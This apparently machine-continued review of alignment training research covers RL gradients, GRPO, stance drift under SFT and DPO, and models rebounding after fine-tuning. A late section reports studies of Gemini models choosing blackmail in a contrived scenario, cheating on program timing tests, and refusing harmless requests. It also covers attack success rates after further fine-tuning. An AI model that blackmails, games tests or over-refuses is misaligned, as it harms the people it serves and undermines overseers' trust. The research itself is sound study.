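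Some conflicts disappear when responses are compared with each other instead of with the group's average. In reinforcement learning with several rewards, a developer may discard a response that is above the average on one reward and below it on another. *GPDPO* (2026) shows that such responses can still provide clear preferences. If both averages are 5, responses with scores of (7, 4) and (6, 3) both look conflicted, but the first is better than the second on both rewards.

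*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for each preference, because people may disagree when they have different expertise or care about different objectives. A reason can turn a contradiction into two compatible examples. If raters split evenly between a cautious answer and a bold one, stating in the prompt whether the user values caution or boldness creates two versions of the prompt, each with a clear answer.

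Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, use this approach in preference-paired fine-tuning (PFT). For each scenario they write two prompts that state opposite values, and train on the matching answers together with an SFT loss:

$$-\lambda_+\log\pi(y_1\mid x,v_1)-\lambda_-\log\pi(y_2\mid x,v_2).$$

Here v₁ and v₂ are the stated values, and λ₊ and λ₋ set how much each side counts. The paper tests this on multiple-choice dilemmas from its own dataset. The table shows how often the model chose an answer that matched the stated value, averaged over the two opposing values.

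| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 66.0% | 51.9% |
| DPO on one value | 60.1% | 67.5% | 78.5% |
| DPO on both values | 75.9% | 73.3% | 87.0% |
| SFT on both values | 79.6% | 59.8% | 86.6% |
| PFT | 85.1% | 75.0% | 88.9% |

Training a model on one value could make it worse at matching the opposite value. After SFT on one side, Qwen2.5 3B matched that value 85 per cent of the time, up from 48, but the opposite value only 35 per cent of the time, down from 64. On the two Qwen models, most of DPO's improvement came from including both sides, but on Llama, training on one side alone gave about three quarters of the improvement. PFT's way of pairing the two sides scored 2 to 5 points higher than the best other method.

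Stating a value helps only if a stable value explains the labels. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" three different scores, and no stated value would reconcile them. Many users also never say what they value. Wang and colleagues try to infer it from a user's earlier choices, but the model still needs a default for new users. On a divided pair, that default must either favour one side or keep the reference model's ranking.

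## Why does reinforcement learning leave some behaviour unchanged?

Reinforcement learning can fail to teach the preferred response even if raters agree on it and the reward model scores it correctly. In RLHF, the policy trains only on responses it generates, whereas in DPO it trains on the preference pairs. If the policy almost never generates anything like the preferred response, it gets almost no signal to do so more often.

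### The policy gradient

Let V be the policy's average reward on a prompt. Reinforcement learning raises it by following the policy gradient, which the training program estimates from samples:

$$\nabla V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Reinforcement learning weights each sampled response by its reward minus the average reward, so responses with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. A response the model never samples contributes nothing to the update.

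Suppose one wanted response has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and each response has a single score in a softmax. If the wanted response has probability p, the average reward is also p, and the gradient on its score is p(1 − p). SFT on the same response has a gradient of 1 − p. The last two columns show how long training with exact gradients would take to raise p to 50 per cent, if a gradient of 1 raises the score by 1 per unit of time.

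| Starting probability | RL gradient | Chance that 8 samples include it | SFT gradient | RL time to 50% | SFT time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99.6% | 0.5 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% | 0.9 | 13 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.999 | 1,013 | 8 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 1.000 | 1,000,000 | 15 |

When a response has a probability of 0.1 per cent, the RL gradient is 250 times weaker than at even odds. The SFT gradient is strongest for such unlikely responses, because the developer supplies the response and the model doesn't have to sample it. DPO doesn't depend on sampling either. With a beta of 0.1, its gradient on the preferred token's score starts at 0.05 however unlikely the token is, provided that the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text.

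Progress under RL is also very uneven. The response takes about 900 of the 1,013 units of time to reach a probability of 1 per cent.

### When all the samples earn similar rewards

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the problem is not limited to rare responses with a reward of 1. For any prompt,

$$\|\nabla V\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,s^{2/3},$$

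where s is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's responses, L is the response length and γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the token scores. If nearly all of the policy's responses earn about the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is poor. A model that takes the same stance in every sample is in this position, which may be one reason PPO does little to change models' stances.

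The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gradient, which can be much smaller. In the worked case, lowering the probability from 50 to 0.1 per cent reduces the limit by a factor of about 6 and the gradient by a factor of 250. The result extends to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common RLHF algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam don't correct this imbalance, because they rescale the gradient only after summing the contributions of all the prompts in a batch. If one prompt contributes 0.25 and another 0.001, the first still has 250 times as much influence after rescaling. Adam could restore the balance if each prompt had its own parameters, but prompts share nearly all of a language model's parameters. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it also scales the summed gradient.

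### Experiments with PPO and supervised fine-tuning

Razin, Zhou and colleagues tested the theory on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many inputs on which the pretrained model's rewards were low and hardly varied. On these inputs the model often continued the text instead of doing the task, such as answering a question about a passage (NarrativeQA) or describing a table in one sentence (ToTTo).

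PPO changed rewards less for inputs whose rewards initially varied little. The correlation between an input's initial reward variation and the size of its later change in reward was 0.48 on NarrativeQA and 0.46 on ToTTo, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 for SFT.

To test whether these results came from PPO taking too few samples, Razin, Zhou and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the exact gradient. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set. Even with the exact gradient, RL failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while SFT reached the maximum quickly. More samples would therefore improve the estimate of the gradient without making a tiny gradient larger.

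A short SFT phase before RL was far more effective than changing RL's settings. On NarrativeQA, PPO reached a training reward of 0.10 with default settings and 0.54 after SFT. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output all gave training rewards of 0.08 or less.

An SFT phase with 40 per cent of the usual steps and 1 per cent of the labelled inputs was enough to reach 96 per cent of the final reward that a full SFT phase gave. SFT teaches the task directly, so part of this reward came from SFT. But the gain during RL was also 5 to 18 times as large after SFT as without it, and far fewer inputs had nearly constant rewards.

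### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

In RLHF, the reward model also affects how much rewards vary. Suppose a policy gives two responses equal probability. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly, but the gradients are 0.25 and 0.005, so the policy learns 50 times more slowly with the second reward model.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow. They tested this with Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts, using ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. The learned reward models in the table differ in whether their training pairs came from Pythia or from UltraFeedback. All rewards are on a common scale.

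| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

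The version with smaller gaps kept every ranking but raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training with one learned model raised the true reward more than training with the true reward itself. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

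These correlations come from only a few reward functions, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. Accuracy matters more in long training, where policies began to exploit the learned models' errors and the true reward levelled off sooner.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate good answers from bad ones in general but give similar scores to all the answers a particular policy generates. In tests with several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies, no single reward model was best for every policy.

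### GRPO and groups without a signal

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, became a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the weight of response i is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If the responses in a group are all wrong or all right, the numerator of every advantage is zero, so the group's rewards have no effect on the update. Many implementations discard these groups, which saves computation but doesn't help the model learn a problem it never solves.

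Dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets the vanishing gradient. If one response in a group of eight is correct, it gets a weight of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. In the worked case, this strengthens the average push on the wanted response from 0.001 to about 0.0026. But all of that push comes from the 0.8 per cent of groups that contain the response, so it takes an average of 125 groups to sample the response once. If its probability were one in a million, it would take 125,000 groups.

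### Can RL reach answers the base model almost never gives?

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem in 0.1 per cent of attempts, it has a 12 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 64 per cent chance in 1,024.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. RLVR made many successes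 more reliable but made some rare ones rarer. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that more questions lost a verified solution after RLVR than gained one.

Some of the base models' extra successes could be lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that RLVR then helps at every k. However, Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by hand. On the hardest school-level problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is an unlikely explanation because code has to pass a set of tests.

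RL can teach a model to solve problems that the base model almost never solves, if the reward gives partial credit. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B Instruct on puzzles in an invented programming language. The model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. After about 100 steps, the success rate was still below 1 per cent, but full solutions had become frequent enough for the pass-or-fail reward to work. The rate stayed that low for another 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole test set.

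*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of plateaus and jumps in learning. The p(1 − p) gradient alone produces a similar curve, because learning is slow while the success rate p is low. A developer who stops during the plateau could easily conclude that the behaviour can't be learned.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that RL's success can depend on how often the base model already chooses the correct step. If the base model rarely does, and a wrong step sometimes leads to the right answer, RL can reinforce the wrong step.

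The choice of problems also matters. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics problems of different difficulty. The table shows pass@128 after 512 steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
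| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems mostly avoided the losses seen with the other choices, but it improved on the base model by about a point at most. With longer training, overall pass@128 fell because the model forgot how to solve easier problems, but it kept rising on problems the base model had never solved. The base model would probably have solved a few of those if given a new set of attempts, but that wouldn't explain a steady rise.

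Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress on hard problems to RL's reliance on features the model already has. The four RL-trained models they examined behaved almost exactly like linear approximations around their starting points, with KL divergences of 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained with SFT, the divergences were 12.7 and 17.9. The models also differed in data and amount of training, so the algorithm may not account for the whole difference.

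Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which limits what it can show about much larger training runs.

### Problems that stay unsolved despite correct samples

A model must produce a correct response for GRPO to learn from its rewards, but that isn't always enough. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) followed hard mathematics problems, which models initially solved less than 10 per cent of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if training produced some correct samples but the success rate was still below 10 per cent when performance on held-out problems levelled off. The table shows the share of hard problems in each group. The rows don't add up to 100 per cent because the first two groups include only problems with the same result in all three runs.

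| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

Chen, He and Zhao tried to make correct samples more plentiful by ensuring that every group of eight contained exactly one correct response, reusing earlier ones when necessary. This slowed learning on the learnable problems and didn't help with the others. Groups of 64 and SFT on correct solutions from another model didn't close the gap either. The SFT result is a reason not to treat the GRUE experiments as a general solution.

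Correct responses to the unlearnable problems had gradients unlike those of responses to other problems, so progress on other problems did little to help with these. The reasoning in these responses was also worse. In one example, the model mistook a solid region for a square, multiplied its area by an unjustified factor of one eighth and got the correct volume. Rewarding that response reinforces a mistake that won't help with other problems.

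Neither finding fully explains why training directly on a problem fails to raise the model's success rate on it. "Unlearnable" is also too strong a word, because the model improved sharply on some of these problems with longer training. Its performance on held-out problems fell at the same time, which suggests that it was memorizing the problems it trained on. Additional pretraining on 20 billion tokens made the gradients of hard problems more like those of other problems, but Chen, He and Zhao did not test whether it made the hard problems learnable.

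### Likelihood displacement in GRPO

Even when a group contains correct responses, penalizing the incorrect ones can cancel much of the correct ones' gain in probability. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this by making one GRPO update on a single question, recording the change in the log-probability of the correct responses, and resetting the model before the next question. The correct responses barely gained probability on some questions and lost it on others. When the update excluded the incorrect responses, the gains were usually much larger.

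The incorrect responses to these questions were often nearly right. In one example, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong response lists the primes correctly, leaves out 29 at a later step and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO gives every token in that response the same negative weight, so it also lowers the probability of the correct steps that the response shares with good solutions. As with CHES in DPO, similarity between hidden embeddings predicts the effect. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools, and finds that incorrect responses do more damage when the model assigns them low probability.

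Dropping the negative weights altogether lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on five benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8. Deng, Ren and colleagues instead removed the penalty only from the tokens where it most risked making correct responses less probable, which raised the average to 41.9. Most of that gain comes from one more correct answer on AIME24, which has only 30 questions. The method also beat GRPO on the other models tested, but the benchmark gains are weaker evidence than the changes in log-probability.

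### Separating exploration from the KL penalty

The KL penalty can't cause the weak signal at the start of training, because the policy is still identical to the reference model and the penalty's gradient is zero. With a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy in the worked case would raise the probability of the wanted response from 0.1 per cent to 96 per cent, but the policy may sample that response too rarely during training to reach that level.

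Exploration remains limited even without the KL penalty. Yue and colleagues trained models with six RL algorithms and no KL term. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. Chen, He and Zhao also removed the penalty, and separately loosened GRPO's limit on increases in token probability. Neither change helped with the unlearnable problems.

The KL penalty can add a further restriction. When Yue and colleagues included it with a coefficient of 0.001, accuracy with one attempt was similar to training without it, but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising, since staying closer to the base model should preserve more of its variety. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual KL penalty confines a model to reasoning that the reference model already supports, and proposes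 reversing the direction of the divergence. However, a strong reward can outweigh the penalty when the reference model does produce a response, even if rarely.

Developers can also reset the reference. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a very small KL penalty. Over time the penalty began to dominate the loss and the updates shrank, so the developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy. After the first reset, validation scores began to improve again with the other settings unchanged. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's stored gradient statistics, so the new reference may not explain all of the improvement.

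## Why do values set in earlier training survive preference training?

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already writes, and by the time it starts, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has shaped much of that, including the side the model takes on contested questions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked these stances through training and found that SFT set them early. Preference training on common datasets usually changed them much less, probably because the paired responses in those datasets seldom differ in the values they express.

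### Measuring a model's stance

The test has 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular points in training, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Averaging these estimates gives each topic a supportive, an opposing and a neutral share. Drift is the change in a share, so if the supportive share on immigration goes from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift is +0.15.

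Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93 per cent of 25,000 answers, so the results don't depend much on the choice of judge. But a stance is a crude measure of a value, because a model whose answers oppose immigration on economic grounds gets the same score as one whose answers oppose it on cultural grounds.

### What SFT sets

Bhatia and colleagues began with base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion). They trained each on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers.

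WildChat and Alpaca are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views, but models trained on them also picked up the stances in the data. On WildChat, Llama 3 3B's neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. About 72 per cent of the WildChat examples on these topics were neutral, and most of the neutral ones in a sample of 500 were refusals. On Alpaca, where 67 per cent of the examples on these topics were supportive, the supportive share rose by 0.15 and the neutral share barely changed.

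### Preference data with little disagreement about values

The next stage was three epochs of PPO, DPO or SimPO on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. The table shows the largest change in any of the three shares after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is fair for abortion but not for climate change, where SimPO raised the supportive share by 0.27.

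They attribute the small changes to a small value gap, meaning that the two responses in a pair express nearly the same stance. They measured this gap by treating each response's three shares as a point and calculating the distance between the two points. Two responses with shares of (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) are 0.12 apart, while full support and full opposition are 1.41 apart. In most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs, the distance was very small, and the responses often differed only in style or tone.

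A preference loss trains on the difference between two responses, so whatever they share largely cancels. If a pair contrasts a clear neutral answer about immigration with a clumsy neutral one, the model can learn the preference perfectly and stay neutral. It can also stay neutral when the two responses take opposing stances, if half the pairs favour support for immigration and half favour opposition, because the contradictory labels largely cancel.

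### Pairs with opposite stances

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5 72B Instruct write a supportive and an opposing response to each. They labelled every supportive response as preferred in one version of the dataset and every opposing response as preferred in the other. The table shows how much the favoured stance gained in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

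| Topic | Stance favoured by the labels | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Opposition | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Opposition | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Opposition | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Average of all 11 topics | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
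| Average of all 11 topics | Opposition | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |

DPO provides the best evidence for the value gap. About 5,700 steps on UltraFeedback changed no share on the three topics above by more than 0.13, while fewer than 900 steps on the new pairs changed some by more than 0.8. So DPO can overturn stances from SFT when the preference data favor different ones. However, the new pairs also all concern contested topics, unlike UltraFeedback, which may account for some of the effect.

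Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the SFT model already leans toward, but moves the model only partway toward one it rarely expresses. Qwen3 4B fits, with average gains of 0.44 toward support and 0.23 toward opposition. Llama 3 3B doesn't, since it moved slightly further toward opposition on average, and its stance on abortion ended up at least 90 per cent opposed.

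Preference training acts on log-odds, so the same push has different effects on a common stance and a rare one. This is a simpler explanation of the asymmetry than the claim that DPO's gradient is strongest when the SFT model already favours the preferred response. That claim is incorrect because every pair starts with the same gradient weight.

| Starting share | After adding 1 to the log-odds | After adding 3 |
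|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 93% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% |

A stance that rises from 2 to 29 per cent moves as far in log-odds as one that rises from 40 to 93 per cent, but the first is still a minority view.

### Why did SimPO and PPO move less?

SimPO has no reference model to keep it close to its starting point, yet on these pairs it moved the model much less than DPO did. The learning rate is a likelier cause than the target margin, which Bhatia and colleagues suspected but which made little difference when changed. The rate was 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for SimPO, a twentieth as large. With Adam, the learning rate largely determines how far each step moves the model. Smaller steps would also explain why SimPO made gains toward support but almost none toward opposition, as the middle column of the table above shows.

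The learning rate can't explain everything, because SimPO moved further than DPO on two of the three UltraFeedback topics. A fairer comparison would tune each method's learning rate, or compare models at the same KL divergence from the SFT model.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. But PPO's low learning rate, the same as SimPO's and a fortieth of SFT's, probably also contributed, as did the lack of variation in reward when a model gives mostly neutral answers.

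PPO's results were very different after SFT on Alpaca. When the labels favoured opposition, the opposing share rose by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.27 under DPO. However, the paper prints identical changes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, so at least one set must be a mistake. If the figures are right for either model, PPO can reverse stances too. Alpaca-trained models take sides more often, so a reward model has more differences in stance to detect.

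The effect of beta in the DPO runs is also puzzling. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller beta reduced drift by keeping the model closer to the reference, but a smaller beta normally lets the model move further away. They show this result only as a chart. Weaker gradients are an unlikely cause, because Adam should compensate for them. Very small betas may instead have damaged the text, as they did for Tulu 2, and GPT-4o may have marked incoherent answers as neutral. The paper's description of the effect could also be reversed.

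### Gemini after SFT alone

Evidence from much larger models supports the same conclusion. In 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind applied only Gemini's SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared the results with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

The researchers compared the SFT-only and production models on decisions in ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, refusals of harmless requests, and unsafe answers to harmful ones. They also tested whether the models would cheat on the timing when told to speed up a program, and compared responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The models scored similarly throughout, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

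They don't extend this claim to other model families, and they warn that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also expect that many of the behaviours their automatic raters flagged in the user prompts were false positives.

The comparison shows that Gemini's later training did not change these properties much, but not whether different training could. For example, reinforcement learning that rewards correct code may provide no training signal to change what a model refuses, just as pairs with no value gap provide none to change its stance. Reinforcement learning can also affect a model indirectly, if an earlier model acquired a trait through it and then wrote SFT examples used to train the later one.

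### Why deleting examples may not remove a trait

If SFT causes an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that show it often works surprisingly badly, according to a follow-up from Google DeepMind. The study examined three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026, choosing blackmail in a highly contrived scenario, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly says it is wrong.

The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model, and varied which model wrote the responses. The date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, but not when the researchers used Olmo's original responses, which came from QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1. Pretraining had therefore not made either trait permanent. Distress, by contrast, hardly depended on which model wrote the responses, but it fell when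 the prompts changed.

Next, the researchers selected the prompts relevant to each behavior. For date confusion, they chose 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, they chose 540 where a response involved role-play.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Present |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
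| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Present, almost unchanged |

Replacing the responses shows the model a different way to behave in those situations. If the prompts are deleted instead, the model has to generalize from Gemini's other responses. The researchers don't know whether it generalizes from milder examples that the filter missed or from a broader impression of what kind of assistant would write such responses. Blackmail transferred especially easily, increasing when Gemini's responses were used on 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1 per cent of the total.

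If the two responses in a preference pair express the same values, training on the pair is like deleting the prompt, because neither gives the model a different stance to replace its existing one.

### Does pretraining pull a model back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trace this persistence to pretraining. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that pretrained models resist changes to their original behaviour and fine-tuned models rebound toward it when later training pushes against the fine-tuning.

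Their theory treats training as data compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. A model that predicts text well can therefore compress it well. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences, and assume that larger models can capture the tree to a greater depth. When a model trains on several datasets together, the probabilities it learns are an average weighted by size:

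$$p=\frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}.$$

According to the theorem, if the pretraining dataset is k times as large as the alignment dataset, adding a small third dataset changes the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

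The theorem doesn't support this conclusion well. It assumes that the model trains on everything at once, but alignment data normally comes last and so has far more influence than its share of the data suggests. If k were 1,000 and all the data were pooled, the alignment data would get only 0.1 per cent of the weight, and the model would hardly be aligned in the first place.

The direction of the change is also doubtful. As the paper defines it, fit rises as the code gets shorter, so the positive derivatives in the theorem mean that fit improves rather than worsens. Pooling can change fit in either direction. Suppose each response is either half or one and a half times as common as average, independently in each dataset, and the pretraining data are ten times as large as the alignment data. Adding a third dataset as large as the alignment data makes the pooled distribution more even. This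 lengthens the code for pretraining data by 0.004 nats per response but shortens the code for alignment data by 0.016 nats. The evidence for elasticity therefore has to come from the experiments.

### Is it easier to go back than forward?

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues split an SFT dataset into thirds and saved the model after training on each one. Each saved model then wrote responses to new prompts. In forward training, an earlier model learned from a later model's responses, and inverse training did the reverse. If models tend to return to their pretrained behavior, inverse training should be easier. The table shows the training losses for the pairing of the first and last saved models.

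| SFT data | Model | Inverse (last to first) | Forward (first to last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama 2 7B | 0.1666 | 0.2346 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 0.2341 | 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.2011 | 0.2542 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.2393 | 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | Llama 2 7B | 0.2845 | 0.2883 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | Llama 3 8B | 0.2277 | 0.2709 |

Inverse training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which also covered Llama 2 13B and the middle saved model. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0961.

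A consistent difference still doesn't prove resistance, because each direction uses different training text. The loss on a dataset D has two parts:

$$\text{loss}=H(D)+\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi).$$

H(D) is the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable it is even to a perfect model. Only the KL term measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. If the first model's responses have an entropy of 0.15 and the last model's have 0.21, and training ends with a KL divergence of 0.02 in both directions, the losses are 0.17 and 0.23. That difference is close to the one for Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, but it comes from entropy rather than resistance. Ji and colleagues don't describe a control for entropy.

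KL divergence can differ by direction. A model that splits its answers 50–50 starts 0.37 nats from a target of 90–10, but a 90–10 model starts 0.51 nats from a target of 50–50. A better test would subtract the entropy and count how many examples the model needs to close the same share of the gap in each direction. Even then, the later model has passed through the earlier one's state, so an easy return could reflect recent training rather than pretraining.

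### Rebound

Ji and colleagues tested rebound by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, or on safe answers to harmful questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the first training started with higher scores, but they lost that advantage after a small amount of opposite training and ended with lower scores. Scores fell quickly at first, then more slowly. The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. Rebound also occurred when the second stage used DPO.

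A pull toward the pretrained state could explain why the scores fall quickly and then level off. It doesn't easily explain why the models that started highest ended lowest, since models pulled toward the same state should end up with similar scores. Ji and colleagues also observed rebound when they reversed the order and trained on negative reviews before positive ones.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account that fits both orders and doesn't need a pull from pretraining. Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned response. In the simplest version of their theory, where raising the score of one response doesn't affect the scores of others, an SFT step changes S in proportion to

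$$S(1-S)\Big[-S\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2+\sum_i(a_i-b_i)\,p_i\Big].$$

Here a is the model's distribution over aligned responses, b is its distribution over misaligned ones, and p is the distribution of the training data. Huang, Chen and Dong call the first two terms in the brackets the rebound force and the last one the driving force. Rebound arises because SFT raises the probability of the target response and lowers the probability of every current response in proportion to how likely it already is.

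The sums of squares measure how narrow each set of responses is. Suppose S is 0.9 and the model spreads its misaligned responses evenly over ten possibilities. If it always uses the same aligned response, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it spreads its aligned responses evenly over ten possibilities too, the force is only −0.08. A model that has learned one stock refusal should therefore be easier to reverse than one that has learned many. The researchers' safety experiments fit this prediction. They also found that models relearned aligned behaviour faster the second time, so later training had not erased all the effects of the earlier training.

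A fast reversal can be misleading, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to become aligned again after only a few good examples. Most of that effect came from a difference in response length between the two datasets. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could move the models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behavior repeatedly.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for individual examples that make a model return to its pretrained behaviour (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*). They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples chosen by the size of their gradients. The table shows how often attacks then succeeded and the KL divergence from the pretrained model.

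| Examples chosen | Qwen2.5 7B: attack success | Qwen2.5 7B: KL from pretrained | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: KL from pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 2.1% | – | 3.2% | – |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 4.9% | 0.68 |
| Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 9.8% | 0.55 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 15.1% | 0.51 |

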